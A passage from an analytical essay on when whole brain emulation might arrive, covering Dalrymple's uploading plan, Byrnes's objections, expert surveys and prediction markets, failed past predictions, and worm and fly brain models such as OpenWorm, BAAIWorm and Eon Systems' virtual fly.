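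His other reasons include the price of specialised equipment, ethical limits on using human brain tissue, and skills that take people years of lab work to learn. Capable robots might remove the need for people to learn those skills, but they would not settle which uses of brain tissue a review board should allow.

The memo quotes this passage with approval and also treats the physical steps as the obstacle, but it differs from Schons on how long those steps would take once everything else requires almost no effort. Schons gave no date conditional on AGI, so his estimate of the late 2040s doesn't contradict a lag of one year. He was explaining why recent AI progress, which falls well short of what the memo assumes, had not persuaded him to choose an earlier date.

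### Dalrymple's proposal to buy an early date

Some people have argued that enough money could bring emulation early without waiting for AGI. In 2023 the researcher David Dalrymple (known online as davidad) presented a plan that he thought might produce human uploads before 2040, given unlimited funding. He defended it in *Does davidad’s uploading moonshot work* (2023), an online dialogue with Sandberg and with Lisa Thiergart of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute.

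Dalrymple would expand the brain and spinal cord 11-fold, to about 1.9 cubic metres, and image them with light microscopes. He would also label dozens of proteins in the neurons' membranes, since these control how a cell responds to a signal. The imaging takes 1.9 × 10¹⁴ microscope-seconds, and ten years contain about 3 × 10⁸ seconds:

1.9 × 10¹⁴ ÷ (3 × 10⁸) ≈ 600,000 microscopes

At $200,000 each, they would cost $120 billion before research and running costs. The host of the dialogue estimated that the whole plan would cost about $500 billion over 15 years.

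Sandberg replied that mass production would bring the price down. If each doubling of output cut the cost of a microscope by a fifth, after 19 doublings one would cost 1.4 per cent as much as the first. But that calculation starts from the first microscope built, and laboratories already own microscopes of this kind. If manufacturers had already built 2,000, for example, reaching 600,000 would take about eight more doublings and reduce the price to roughly a sixth of today's.

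Dalrymple also described a cheaper version, which uses X-rays from a synchrotron, a type of particle accelerator. If X-ray stations became ten times faster, 300 of them could scan the expanded brain in ten years for about $3 billion. But X-rays reveal very little about which proteins are present, so this version works only if the proteins can be predicted from the shape of a neuron and its synapses. Testing whether they can would require protein labels on samples from every brain region, and Dalrymple was about 70 per cent confident that membrane proteins would be an obstacle. The memo's author is even more sceptical, and estimates that a related X-ray method, at its current speed, would take millions of years to scan a human brain.

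Sandberg's deeper worry was whether researchers could use living tissue to test and correct simulations built from scans. A team might keep adjusting its model until it fitted the data, without learning which measurement was missing. Dalrymple proposed practising on organoids, small clumps of human neurons grown in a dish. Researchers could record an organoid while it was alive, scan it, and see whether a model built from the scan predicted the recording. Thiergart wasn't sure that this would carry over to a brain, where a region's activity may depend on signals from elsewhere.

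Dalrymple ranked computer vision as the easiest part for AI to speed up, followed by modelling, smarter use of microscopes, and the engineering of new ones. He put planning and maintaining a huge manufacturing operation last, because it needs something close to superintelligence. The memo's shortest dates assume AI at that level.

Dalrymple's date is also for a lesser achievement. In the comments below the dialogue, he wrote that uploads made by any process he knew of would probably be unable to learn or form memories, and that he was no longer pursuing uploading. The memo's schedule includes 3 to 12 months for the rules of learning, which his version could mostly skip. So even if his plan had worked, it would not have shown that money alone can produce, by 2040, an emulation that learns. According to the memo, spending on the scale of the AI industry's would bring emulation forward, but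 nobody is likely to provide it before AGI.

### Whether understanding the brain yields AI first

Steven Byrnes, who studies neuroscience for its bearing on AI safety, replied to Dalrymple a day later. *8 examples informing my pessimism on uploading without reverse engineering* (Byrnes, 2023) distinguishes two routes to emulation. In the first, researchers measure and model how each kind of neuron turns inputs into outputs, connect the models according to a scan, and run the result without knowing what any part is for. In the second, they work out the brain's learning algorithms, then load a particular person's memories into a program they understand.

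He thinks the first route will probably fail, because neurons do too many odd things that nobody would think to measure. For example, animals that feel sick hours after a new taste will then avoid it. The taste sets off two chemical changes in certain neurons, one fading after about three hours and the other after about eight. Someone who assumed that a neuron's behaviour depended only on the past few seconds would collect data that made no sense. Another example is the cells that release the hormone oxytocin during suckling, which fire in synchronised bursts. After the first key experiments, biologists took another twenty years to build a model that reproduced the bursts, even though they knew exactly what they were trying to explain.

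These cases also suggest a problem with the memo's plan to learn the rules from neurons in dishes. Oxytocin cells coordinate partly through chemicals that leak from their dendrites and spread through the tissue, so a neuron grown in isolation might never show the effect. Faster AI scientists would not solve that problem by running the same experiment more often. However, the twenty years reflect the pace of a few small groups of people, so they are weak evidence of how quickly AGI could do the same work.

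Byrnes quotes the opposing view from Robin Hanson's *The Age of Em*, which argues that evolution built brains to process signals reliably, so the parts that carry signals should be fairly well insulated from the rest of the cell's chemistry. Engineers have already made artificial ears without copying everything in a real one. If Hanson is right, researchers could leave out most of the oddities. But hearing is close to the edge of the nervous system, where engineers know what the output should be, and that is much less true of the cortex.

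If only the second route works, the knowledge needed for emulation would also let people build brain-like AI without scanning anyone. Byrnes estimates that any period with uploads but without such AI would last a couple of years at most. In a later comment, he said he expects uploads, if they come at all, to come through reverse engineering. *A case that whole brain emulation research is net harmful*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, argues that a partial understanding of the brain may be enough to improve AI, even though a partial emulation is useless as an emulation. In that case, partial progress would bring AI forward first.

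The memo expresses doubt that neuroscience still contributes much to AI, and estimates that spending $100 million on emulation would bring AGI forward by about a day. That doesn't refute Byrnes. If present AI methods lead to AGI, emulation comes second anyway. His argument matters most if those methods stall, because it implies that even then emulation could arrive only shortly before AGI.

A commenter on Byrnes's post suggested skipping the neuroscience by filming and monitoring mice in detail, then training a neural network to control a digital mouse until it behaved like the real ones. AI could make this practical quite soon. By the 2008 definition, the result would be a simulation rather than an emulation, so counting it would give an earlier arrival year by changing the target.

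### When AGI might arrive

A lag of a year or two between AGI and emulation is small compared with the uncertainty about when AGI will arrive. The memo's author expects AGI within 20 years, and probably within five to ten, but gives no argument for this. Counting from 2026, AGI in five years would put emulation in 2032 or 2033, and AGI in 20 years would put it in 2047 or 2048. If AGI takes 20 years and Schons's optimistic assumptions hold, people could build an emulation without AGI at about the same time.

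The date also depends on what counts as AGI. The forecasting website Metaculus has separate questions for "weakly general AI" and for the first general AI system. The memo's lag of six to 12 months assumes AI far better than people at research, so adding it to a date for weakly general AI would mean counting from the wrong event.

### What this does to dependence on history

Emulation can now arrive by either of two routes, and the earlier one sets the date:

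arrival = min(date without AGI, AGI date + lag)

Suppose that people would manage it by 2060 without AGI, and that the lag is two years. These figures are invented.

| AGI arrives | Emulation arrives | If neuroscience ran ten years later | If AI ran ten years later |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2033 | 2035 | 2035 | 2045 |
| 2050 | 2052 | 2052 | 2060 |
| 2065 | 2060 | 2067 | 2060 |

In the first two rows, losing a decade of neuroscience doesn't delay emulation, while losing a decade of AI research delays it by eight or ten years. The past decisions that matter in those rows are the ones that affect when AGI arrives, such as who paid for chips and which methods AI researchers tried. Brain-mapping grants matter only in the last row, or if they shorten the lag between AGI and emulation.

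The memo estimates how much an extra $100 million spent on emulation before AGI would shorten the wait for emulation afterwards. Its author guesses how many months all the pre-AGI work on emulation would save, then attributes a share of those months to the $100 million.

| AGI arrives in | Other spending on emulation before then | Share of the total from an extra $100 million | Months saved by the whole field | Months saved by the $100 million |
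|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3 years | $100 million | 50% | 0.5 | 0.25 |
| 5 years | $250 million | 30% | 1 | 0.3 |
| 10 years | $600 million | 15% | 2 | 0.3 |
| 20 years | $3 billion | 3% | 3 | 0.1 |

So $100 million would save about nine days at most. This estimate is very rough because the figures for how many months the whole field would save aren't based on data. They are low because the author assumes that hardly anyone can work out the rules of learning before AI is close to AGI. If the field saved a year instead of two months in the ten-year case, the same $100 million would save nearly two months. Regardless of these guesses, spending beforehand can't save more than a year if the lag is only a year. If AGI is late, the same money could matter much more, because Schons estimates that it would pay for the small-animal work on which his later stages depend.

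The estimated lag also assumes that somebody wants an emulation. By the memo's central estimate, running one would cost $40,000 an hour. A senior professional costs about $200 an hour and AI would cost even less, so no employer would have a reason to buy an emulation. The first one would need a patron who wanted it for science or personal survival, and a government willing to allow it. The memo's figures are therefore for when emulation becomes possible, and the wait for a patron could be much longer than the laboratory work.

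Whether history still matters with the inputs held fixed depends largely on whether the AGI date counts as an input. If it does, the history of AI has no separate effect, because it acts through that date. If the inputs are only the price of computing, money, staff and knowledge of neurons, two histories could match on all of them and still reach AGI decades apart, because researchers in one found a method that those in the other missed. Emulation could then arrive decades apart too.

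## Expert surveys, prediction platforms and past predictions

Each forecast discussed so far comes from one person or a small team. Surveys and prediction platforms combine the guesses of many people, but their dates don't agree any better. The median neuroscientist in a 2024 survey expected the first human emulation around 2125, while the median forecast on Metaculus in 2025 was 2073.

### The neuroscientist survey

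Zeleznikow-Johnston, Kendziorra and McKenzie (2025), in *What are memories made of?*, surveyed 312 neuroscientists, mostly about how brains store long-term memories. They invited one group of researchers who study engrams, the physical traces that memories leave in the brain, and another group found through the abstracts of COSYNE, a conference on computational and systems neuroscience.

| | Engram researchers | COSYNE neuroscientists |
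|---|---|---|
| Working email addresses | 273 | 3,830 |
| Responses | 33 | 279 |
| Response rate | 12.1% | 7.3% |
| Finished the survey | 25 | 205 |
| Reward for finishing | $75 | $20 |

The survey defined an emulation as a digital brain that copies the original's internal causal structure so closely that their behaviour is indistinguishable. This describes a copy of an individual, not a generic emulation. Respondents gave the years by which they were 10, 50 and 90 per cent confident that somebody would have emulated a worm, a mouse and a human.

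| Median answer | 10% confident | 50% confident | 90% confident |
|---|---|---|---|
| Worm (*C. elegans*) | 2035 | 2045 | 2055 |
| Mouse | 2045 | 2065 | 2095 |
| Human | 2075 | 2125 | 2200 |

Respondents had to pick from a fixed list of years, in steps of ten from 2025 to 2095, followed by 2125, 2150, 2200 and "Never". The instructions were to round to the closest option, so someone who thought 2108 should have chosen 2095, and someone who thought 2112 should have chosen 2125. Their four-year difference would become 30 years in the data. The median of 2125 therefore shows only that the middle respondent's date was between about 2110 and 2137. If opinion was almost evenly split around 2110, a few different respondents would have changed the published median to 2095.

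The list is even coarser at the late end, where anyone whose 90 per cent date was 2400 had to choose between 2200 and "Never". Eight of its eleven dates fall before 2100, so some respondents may have taken earlier dates as normal and answered earlier than they otherwise would have.

Self-selection could distort the results in either direction. Only 230 people finished the survey, or 5.6 per cent of those with working addresses. The invitation mentioned the neuroscience of memory but not emulation, so people probably didn't choose to start because of strong views on emulation. Such views could still have influenced who finished, because the questions about dates came in the fifth of six parts, after several questions about reading memories from preserved brains. People who dropped out after the opening questions resembled the others in age, education and publications, but they may have held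 different opinions.

### Whether emulation is possible in principle

The survey's respondents also estimated the probability that an emulation could in theory reproduce an animal's long-term memory behaviour. The median estimate was 40 per cent if researchers had a detailed structural map of the animal's brain but recordings of activity only from other members of its species. It rose to 62 per cent if they also had recordings from the same animal.

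These figures are hard to reconcile with the dates. At least half of those who answered were 90 per cent confident of a human emulation by about 2200, but something with a 62 per cent chance of being possible can't have a 90 per cent chance of happening. Some respondents may have expected a different method to work. Others probably took the question about dates to mean "if it can be done, when?" On that reading, the chance of a human emulation by 2125 is nearer 31 per cent (0.62 × 0.5), though multiplying two medians is crude. Sandberg's median of 2064 needs the same kind of correction, because it leaves out scenarios in which emulation never arrives.

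Respondents were also divided in a way the medians don't show. On an easier question, whether a preserved brain would retain enough information to decode at least some memories, answers clustered around 10 per cent and 75 per cent, with the median of 41 per cent falling between the two groups. Respondents tended to assume that their colleagues agreed with them: their own estimates correlated strongly (0.76) with their guesses about everyone else's. Self-reported expertise in memory, preservation or modelling made no significant difference. In the comments, some described their answers as "wild speculation".

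### What prediction platforms show

Metaculus takes forecasts from the public and scores forecasters once the outcome is known. Two of its questions are directly about emulation. *Will human brain emulation be the first successful route* (2016) is about whether emulation will come before other human-level AI, and *When will the human brain first be successfully emulated in full?* (2019) is about the date.

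In October 2025, the median date among 173 Metaculus forecasters was November 2073, with a 25% chance of emulation before January 2042 and a 25% chance that it would come after 2207. The median neuroscientist surveyed gave emulation only about a 10% chance by around 2073. Part of the gap may come from definitions, since the survey required behaviour indistinguishable from that of a particular original. Metaculus forecasters also have little incentive to be accurate, because the question closes in 2100 and may not resolve until 2300, so few can expect to see their score.

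The forecast date has barely moved in the available data. It was March 2073 in mid-September 2025, as listed beside Metaculus' *If a whole human brain is successfully emulated by 2100* (2019), and Metaculus showed November 2073 in early November. The number of forecasters stayed at 173 from mid-October, so the date may partly reflect old forecasts that nobody had revisited.

In October 2025, 434 forecasters gave emulation a 1 per cent chance of coming first, down from 5 per cent at an earlier date, when 408 had answered. The forecast on a similar Metaculus question, whether mind uploading will happen before AGI, fell from 1 per cent in October 2025 to 0.5 per cent in July 2026, when it had 92 forecasters.

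Such a fall can happen without anyone expecting emulation later. Suppose a forecaster gives emulation a 1 per cent chance by 2035 and 5 per cent by 2045, and never changes those numbers. If she expects AGI in 2045, she thinks emulation has about a 5 per cent chance of coming first. If rapid AI progress then leads her to expect AGI in 2035, that chance drops to 1 per cent.

The rules of the older question have changed as well. Metaculus' *Brain Emulation Produces First Human AI*, an earlier version of the same page, records an October 2018 edit that makes the question resolve as ambiguous, instead of "no", if neither emulation nor human-level AI exists by 2060. Under the old rule, someone who gives 2 per cent to emulation coming first by 2060, 48 per cent to AI and 50 per cent to neither should forecast 2 per cent. Under the new rule the "neither" cases drop out, so with the same beliefs she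 should forecast 2 ÷ (2 + 48), or 4 per cent.

Platform forecasters also don't seem to expect emulation soon after AGI. In November 2025, they gave it a 1 per cent chance of happening within five years of AGI, on the question *5y after AGI human mind uploading* (will_aldred, 2024). The LessWrong memo gives a lag of a little over a year, but it assumes superintelligent AI and somebody willing to pay.

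Probabilities are much higher on Manifold, where people bet play money. In February 2026, *Will a human brain (mind) be successfully uploaded into a computer* put the chance before 2075 at 74 per cent, up from 73 per cent the previous April. It requires a particular person's memories, personality and consciousness to survive the transfer, and at least ten signatories to endorse the claim. This test is stricter than the one on Metaculus, so the probability should be lower, not higher. But only 15 people had traded by February, and anyone who thinks the price is wrong has to wait up to half a century to profit.

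For *Futures with Digital Minds*, Caviola and Saad (2025) surveyed 67 researchers and forecasters about digital minds, meaning computer systems that have subjective experience and at least roughly a human's capacity for welfare. The median chance that the first such system will be a brain simulation was 15 per cent, compared with 50 per cent for a machine-learning system and 20 per cent for none ever existing. The 15 per cent is compatible with the 1 per cent on Metaculus because the first AGI could match human abilities without feeling anything, which would leave emulation a chance to be the first digital mind later. Caviola and Saad warn that their sample probably contains too many people who find digital minds plausible.

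### Individual researchers

A brain scientist at the Georgia Institute of Technology fully expects mind uploading to work one day, but would be "shocked" if it did within 100 years. This comes from an article from about 2025, quoted in Slashdot's *Uploading the Human Mind Could One Day Become a Reality, Predicts Neuroscientist*. The scientist thinks a complete map of the human brain may be possible in a few decades. The work after that would take much longer, because each neuron constantly adjusts how it works and nobody knows how much of that detail a model needs.

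None of the six researchers in the McGovern Institute's *Can (and should) consciousness be uploaded to a machine?* offered a date for humans. Ila Fiete, a professor at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT), thinks consciousness transfer could be possible. Her colleague Alan Jasanoff finds it hard to imagine given what is known now, but adds "never say never!" Jeffrey Brown, a doctoral student who builds AI tools for mapping brains, says there is no agreement on how good an emulation has to be. The article puts a complete map of the mouse brain another 10 to 15 years away, whereas Schons thought five years might be enough.

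Another doctoral student, Davy Deng, told an audience at MIT that people in Silicon Valley lean forward when he mentions whole-brain emulation, while people in Boston give him suspicious looks. If he is right, a survey's median could depend a good deal on where its organisers recruit.

### Which past predictions have fallen due

Some predictions are old enough to check. In 2009 the neuroscientist Henry Markram promised a simulated human brain within ten years. The 2045 Initiative, which the Russian businessman Dmitry Itskov founded in 2011, planned to put a living human brain into a robot body by 2025 and to transfer a personality to an artificial brain by 2035. The inventor Ray Kurzweil called the end of the 2030s a conservative date for successful uploading in *The Singularity Is Near* (2005). In *The Age of Em* (2016), Robin Hanson expected emulations within roughly a century.

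In *The Prospects of Whole Brain Emulation within the next Half-Century* (2013), Daniel Eth and two co-authors described four scenarios, depending on whether tiny probes for recording inside the brain would work and whether the culture around emulation would be cooperative or competitive. They thought the most likely scenario was one in which emulation exists by 2063 and people use it fairly cooperatively. *Brain uploading by October 2028?* (Clark, 2025) reports a much earlier date, from an AI forecast that lists brain uploading as an emerging technology in April 2028 and an existing one six months later.

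| Prediction | Year made | Due | Result by October 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Markram: a simulated human brain | 2009 | 2019 | Failed |
| 2045 Initiative: a living brain in a robot body | About 2011 | 2025 | Failed |
| AI forecast passed on by Clark: uploading exists | 2025 | October 2028 | Not yet due |
| 2045 Initiative: a personality in an artificial brain | About 2011 | 2035 | Not yet due |
| Kurzweil: successful uploading | 2005 | End of the 2030s | Not yet due |
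| Eth and co-authors: emulation exists | 2013 | 2063 | Not yet due |
| Hanson: emulations exist | 2016 | Around 2116 | Not yet due |

Both predictions whose deadlines have passed were wrong, though one was for a robot body, not an emulation. Only predictions with short deadlines can be checked so far, and these two came from people promoting their own projects. Their failure is a reason to distrust the next promise of emulation within ten years, but it is only weak evidence against a forecast for 2063. Schons's date of about 2029 to 2034 for an animal with under a million neurons will be a more useful test, because he gives a budget and a method. If somebody spends the money and the emulation doesn't work, Schons's later dates will lose most of their support.

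### Whether forecasts followed the inputs

If forecasters compute the arrival year from inputs, their dates should move when those inputs turn out differently than they expected. Several inputs have, including the cost of suitable hardware and of proofreading. Yet the published dates don't form a trend. In order of publication, they are before mid-century, 2063 to 2064, 2125, 2073 and the late 2040s.

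That sequence can't serve as a test, because the definitions and the forecasters changed along with the dates. According to *Will whole brain emulation matter for the AI transition?*, expert timelines mostly refer to simulating a brain for a few seconds, which is much easier than the neuroscientists' target. The forecasts came from philosophers, volunteers on a website and neuroscientists, who would probably have disagreed even if they had all answered on the same day.

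Comparing the overall results of two AI surveys can miss changes in opinion when different people answer each one. *Forecasting AI Progress* reports that machine-learning researchers surveyed in 2019 gave an overall date for human-level AI that did not differ significantly from that of a 2016 survey. But among the people who answered both surveys, the date with a 50 per cent chance moved from 2062 to 2076. Nobody has published a comparable repeat survey on emulation.

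Eth wrote in the comments to Manifold's *Conditional on no AGI, will a human brain be uploaded before 2053?* that he had become much more pessimistic about emulation before AGI. He now puts the chance at around 3 per cent, citing Byrnes on how hard it is to capture everything a neuron does. Schons became more optimistic between 2023 and 2026, largely because brain mapping had become cheaper.

Eth changed his mind because the neuroscience looked harder, and Schons because scanning looked cheaper. News about scanning should matter little to someone who thinks neuroscience is the bottleneck. The same reasoning could explain why cheap computing hasn't made the pooled forecasts earlier. To check this, researchers would have to ask forecasters which input they expect to be the bottleneck and when they expect it to be ready. The published medians don't include that information.

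Forecasts have changed most clearly on the questions about order, where emulation's estimated chance of coming first has fallen as AI has improved. The Metaculus date for emulation itself moved eight months further into the future between mid-September and mid-October 2025, just as Zanichelli and colleagues published their report. The middle half of that forecast spans 165 years, so the shift is probably noise.

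### A survey question about a changed past

None of these surveys can show whether the date depends on history, because they only record forecasts for the world as it is, not what the same people would have predicted given a different past. The gap between a respondent who says 2050 and one who says 2150 measures disagreement. The range between one person's 10 and 90 per cent dates reflects both luck and ignorance, as Sandberg's ranges do.

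Conditional forecasts come closer to showing how a different history would change the date, but they also reflect whatever else is likely to differ when the condition holds. Eth thought there was about a 1 per cent chance of emulation arriving first and by 2053, and a 40 per cent chance of no AGI by then. Dividing the first by the second gave him a 2.5 per cent chance of emulation by 2053 without AGI. But a world with no AGI by 2053 is likely to be one where chips stopped improving or governments restricted research, and either could hold back emulation too, so the 2.5 per cent includes those effects. A forecast about a different history needs to specify both what changes and what happens to everything else.

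A suitable version would first define the event: the first computer model that behaves like a person and can learn, and does so by reproducing the workings of a human brain, at any speed and without having to copy a particular individual. It could then ask:

1. By what years are you 10, 50 and 90 per cent confident that such a model will have run, and how likely is it that none ever will?
2. Suppose that the group that introduced expansion microscopy in 2015 had narrowly lost its funding beforehand and turned to other work. Everything earlier is unchanged, and everything later follows as you think it would have. How many years earlier or later would the first human emulation arrive, and how would its chance of arriving by 2100 change?
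3. Make the same change, but keep the following as they are in actual history, in every year until emulation arrives: the price of computing, the cost of scanning and proofreading a cubic millimetre of brain, money, staff, and the share of cell types with a tested model. What are your answers to question 2 now?
4. Imagine 100 reruns of actual history from the start of 2015, with those same inputs in every year and the same facts about how brains work. How many years would separate the 10th arrival from the 90th?

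The second question measures what respondents believe about total dependence on history, the third about dependence with inputs held fixed, and the fourth about spread due to chance. The second and third ask for a difference in years because people's dates vary so much. If the 230 people who finished the neuroscientist survey had instead been split in half, with one half dating emulation in the actual world and the other in the changed one, and answers within each half had a standard deviation of 50 years, the difference between the two averages would have a margin of error of about plus or minus 13 years. A real effect of five years would be too small to detect. A list of dates that jumps from 2095 to 2125 could not record a five-year difference even if the same person answered both versions. When asked for the difference directly, a person who expects emulation in 2050 and one who expects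 it in 2150 can both say that losing expansion microscopy would delay it by three years.

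## What attempts on worms, flies, fish and mice show

Nobody will be able to check a forecast of human emulation for decades. Small animals allow an earlier check, because researchers have had some of the inputs for emulating them for years. The table shows Schons's October 2025 counts for two of these inputs.

| Animal | Complete wiring map of the brain | Largest share of neurons recorded at once |
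|---|---|---|
| Worm (*C. elegans*) | Yes, from nine animals | 50% |
| Fruit fly | Yes, from two animals | 1% |
| Larval zebrafish | In progress | About 80% |
| Mouse | No, only about one cubic millimetre | 2% |
| Human | No | Close to zero |

Computing power is not an obstacle to emulating the worm, fly or fish, since a modern laptop can run a simple model of an insect's brain. Chips of the 1980s were enough for a worm, so a forecaster who thought emulation needed only a connectome and computing power would have expected a worm emulation by about 1990. As of October 2026, there is still no worm emulation that biologists generally accept.

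### The worm since 1986

According to Scientific American, scientists charted the worm's 302 neurons by hand with coloured pencils and published its connectome in 1986. They hoped the map would help them reverse-engineer the animal's behaviour, according to Discover's *We're This Close To Reverse Engineering A Nervous System* (2023). But in 2022, *Fixed Point Attractor Theory Bridges Structure and Function in C. elegans* still called the understanding of how this wiring produces behaviour "far from complete".

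The best-known attempt to build a digital worm is OpenWorm, which volunteers started in 2011. In *OpenWorm*, Sarma, Lee and colleagues (2018) describe two programs that run in sequence. The first, c302, calculates the electrical activity of the neurons and muscles, and then the level of calcium in each muscle. The second, Sibernetic, converts the calcium levels into muscle force. It represents the worm's body as a mass of particles in a fluid or gel, and the body bends and moves when the muscles contract. The team can then compare this movement with videos of real worms.

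In the 2018 version, the modellers set the neurons' activity by hand at the start of this chain. No signals went back from the body to the brain, so the virtual worm could not feel what it touched. Its movement therefore tested the muscles and body more than the wiring. Biologists had also measured only a small minority of the worm's ion channels, the pores that give a neuron its electrical properties, and OpenWorm planned to fill the gaps with data on related channels from other species. Sarma and colleagues themselves judged the model's level of detail "inadequate for biological research".

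BAAIWorm, which Lei Ma's team at Peking University published in December 2024, sends signals both ways between brain and body, according to the National Biomedical Imaging Center's *Lei Ma's Team Develops a Data-Driven Integrative Model of C. elegans*. Its virtual worm zigzags towards an attractive substance much as a real one does. The simulated brain contains 136 neurons that earlier studies had linked to sensing and movement, fewer than half of the real animal's total.

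Lifeboat Foundation's *An integrative data-driven model simulating C. elegans brain, body and environment interactions* (2025) reports that placing and connecting the neurons gave the model the right structure but unrealistic network activity. The team then adjusted the strength of each connection and whether it excited or inhibited the next cell, details the connectome lacked. This improved the match with real activity, but the real connections may have different values. Zanichelli and colleagues point out that recordings of undisturbed activity are often not enough to determine such values, because many combinations can produce the same activity.

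BAAIWorm's connections also stay fixed while it runs, so it cannot learn, whereas real worms learn to associate smells with experiences. Schons considers the behaviour of both digital worms limited and often inaccurate, but remarkable given how little funding they had.

Many other worm models deliberately leave out the mechanism. *A data-driven biology-based network model reproduces C. elegans premotor neural dynamics* describes several that reproduce how a worm switches between crawling forwards and backwards. One treats the switches as random jumps between a few states, with probabilities fitted to observation. Such a model can closely match the timing of real worms, but by Sandberg and Bostrom's definition it is a simulation rather than an emulation.

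### Four explanations for the delay

Schons mainly blames a shortage of recordings. The best ones capture about half of a worm's neurons when it is held still and less than a third when it can crawl. A crawling worm's head swings nearly twice its width every second, and the worm twists into shapes that no current software can follow. If this explanation is right, how easily an animal can be filmed matters more than how small it is, and larval zebrafish should be emulated before worms, flies or mice.

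Another possibility is that the map omits too much of how neurons affect each other. It shows where two neurons touch, but not how strong the connection is. Andrew Leifer's team at Princeton University measured these effects directly by activating one neuron at a time and watching the rest. They used optogenetics, which makes chosen neurons respond to light. The project took seven years and nearly 10,000 stimuli, according to Medical Xpress (2023).

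The resulting *Neural signal propagation atlas of Caenorhabditis elegans* covers 23,433 pairs of neurons, about a quarter of the 90,902 pairs that the worm's 302 neurons form when each direction is counted separately. It shows that neurons also influence each other quickly through chemicals released outside synapses, which a wiring map cannot capture.

Models built from the 1986 wiring diagram had matched functional maps of this kind poorly. But The Transmitter's *Worms help untangle brain structure/function mystery* reports two preprints in which the wiring could still predict neural activity. The wiring therefore seems to contain some, but not all, of the information needed to predict activity. If so, larger connectomes will have the same problem until researchers measure the missing signals or learn to infer them from the tissue.

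Worms may also differ too much from one another. Modellers usually combine wiring from one animal with recordings from others, so if the differences matter, the model would fit poorly even if every measurement were perfect. Zanichelli and colleagues call datasets with both wiring and recordings from the same individual exceptionally rare. Such differences would also be a problem for generic emulations, whose builders hope to pool data from many brains.

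Finally, few people have worked on the problem. By 2018 OpenWorm had over 90 contributors in 16 countries but no central funding, and a task could wait months for a volunteer with the right skills. If neglect is the explanation, larger brains could be emulated about as soon as somebody pays for the work. Europe's Human Brain Project gives some reason to doubt this, because it had roughly €1 billion and still found several of its goals harder than expected. But a mammal's brain is much harder to emulate than a worm's, so the same money might have been enough for worms.

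| Explanation | What it predicts for larger brains | A test on worms |
|---|---|---|
| Too few neurons recorded | Zebrafish come before flies and mice | Record over 90 per cent of a crawling worm's neurons and refit an existing model |
| Unknown strengths and signals outside synapses | Wiring maps alone fall short in every species | Measure these effects and put them into a model without further fitting |
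| Differences between individuals | Models from pooled data do worse than models of one animal | Model a recorded worm with its own wiring, then with another worm's |
| Too little money and staff | Progress follows spending | Pay for a large project that uses existing methods |

The atlas is the best evidence so far, and it favours the view that wiring maps leave out something important, though it doesn't rule out the other explanations. More money would pay for more recordings, which would help reveal the missing connection strengths.

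### A fly brain built from wiring

Shiu, Sterne and colleagues (2024), in *A Drosophila computational brain model reveals sensorimotor processing*, tested how far wiring alone can go. They modelled 127,400 fruit fly neurons as "leaky integrate-and-fire" units, one of the simplest kinds of model neuron that produces spikes. Each neuron has a voltage v that leaks back towards a resting level of −52 millivolts. Inputs from other neurons add up to a drive, g, which pushes the voltage up or down and itself fades within milliseconds:

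dv/dt = (g − (v + 52)) ÷ 20

dg/dt = −g ÷ 5

Time is in milliseconds and voltage in millivolts. If v reaches −45, the neuron fires and returns to rest. In each neuron that receives its signal, g changes 1.8 milliseconds later by 0.275 millivolts for every synapse between the two, rising if the sender is excitatory and falling if it is inhibitory. By these equations, about 160 excitatory synapses would have to act at the same moment to make a resting neuron fire.

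The team took the number of synapses from the connectome. Software predicted which neurotransmitter each neuron releases, and the team used the predictions to decide whether the neuron excites or inhibits others. The 0.275 was the only number they were free to adjust, because the rest came from earlier experiments and models, whereas BAAIWorm's builders tuned the connections throughout their network.

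In one test the team activated the virtual neurons that taste sugar and watched a motor neuron that helps extend the proboscis, the fly's feeding tube. With the real wiring and the sugar neurons firing 100 times a second, the motor neuron fired in every run. When the team shuffled the connection strengths at random, it fired in only one run out of 100. The result therefore depends on the fly's actual wiring.

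The researchers also compared the model with living flies. In the largest comparison, they used light to activate 106 types of neuron and checked whether the proboscis moved. The model predicted movement for 11 types, and ten of them did cause it. It predicted no movement for the other 95, but four of those caused some. The model was therefore right about 101 of the 106 types, though always answering "no movement" would have been right about 92. Its more impressive result was identifying ten of the 14 types that caused movement, with only one false alarm.

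The team could check 164 of the model's predictions, and 91 per cent were correct, or 84 per cent without the large comparison. Some of the correct predictions were surprising. Earlier work had suggested that one class of taste neurons, called Ir94e, attracts flies to low concentrations of salt. The model correctly predicted that activating these neurons in living flies would suppress feeding on weak sugar but would not stop feeding on strong sugar.

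### What was switched off

Schons describes most of this virtual brain as silenced. More precisely, the team gave every neuron a baseline firing rate of zero, so the model is inactive without a stimulus. Even when the sugar neurons fired 200 times a second, only 455 neurons responded, fewer than 0.4 per cent of the total.

A living brain is never this quiet, and the difference explains some of the model's mistakes. When the team activated a type of neuron called Phantom in real flies, the flies extended their proboscis. Phantom is probably inhibitory, and seems to inhibit a second type of neuron that normally inhibits a third. In the model, the second type is already silent, so inhibiting it changes nothing.

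Shiu and colleagues traced another mistake to the model's omission of neuropeptides, which are small signalling proteins. A type of neuron called Usnea matters for feeding in real flies but not in the model. Blocking neuropeptide production in those neurons had the same effect on flies as silencing the neurons. The model also leaves out direct electrical links between neurons, the shapes of the cells, and internal states such as hunger.

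The fly results suggest that a lack of whole-brain recordings isn't always what holds models back. Researchers have recorded only about 1 per cent of a fly's neurons at once, compared with half of a worm's, yet the fly model makes better predictions with less fitting. The comparison somewhat favours the fly, because feeding and grooming use short pathways from sensation to movement that biologists had already studied in detail. The model might do much worse on behaviour that depends on constant background activity, such as sleep or a search for food that lasts several minutes.

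### The embodied fly of 2026

The video that Eon Systems released in March 2026 shows its virtual fly walking towards food, stopping to clean dust off its antennae, and eating. Eon's chief executive, Michael Andregg, then seemed to confirm on social media that the company had uploaded a fly, according to Carboncopies Foundation's *No, a Fruit Fly has not been uploaded*.

Eon Systems' more modest technical account, *How the Eon Team Produced a Virtual Embodied Fly* (2026), explains that the team joined three existing pieces: the 2024 brain model, a separate model of the fly's visual system, and a virtual body with 87 joints. The brain and body exchange signals every 15 milliseconds. For example, virtual dust activates touch neurons in the antennae, and the brain model's response triggers grooming.

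A real fly has more than 1,000 descending neurons, which carry commands from the brain to the body. Eon uses only a few, mainly to control speed, steering and grooming, plus a motor neuron for feeding. The team set by hand how strongly each one affects the body. The leg movements come from separate software trained to imitate how real flies walk. So the connectome helps determine when the simulated fly turns or grooms, but not how it moves its legs.

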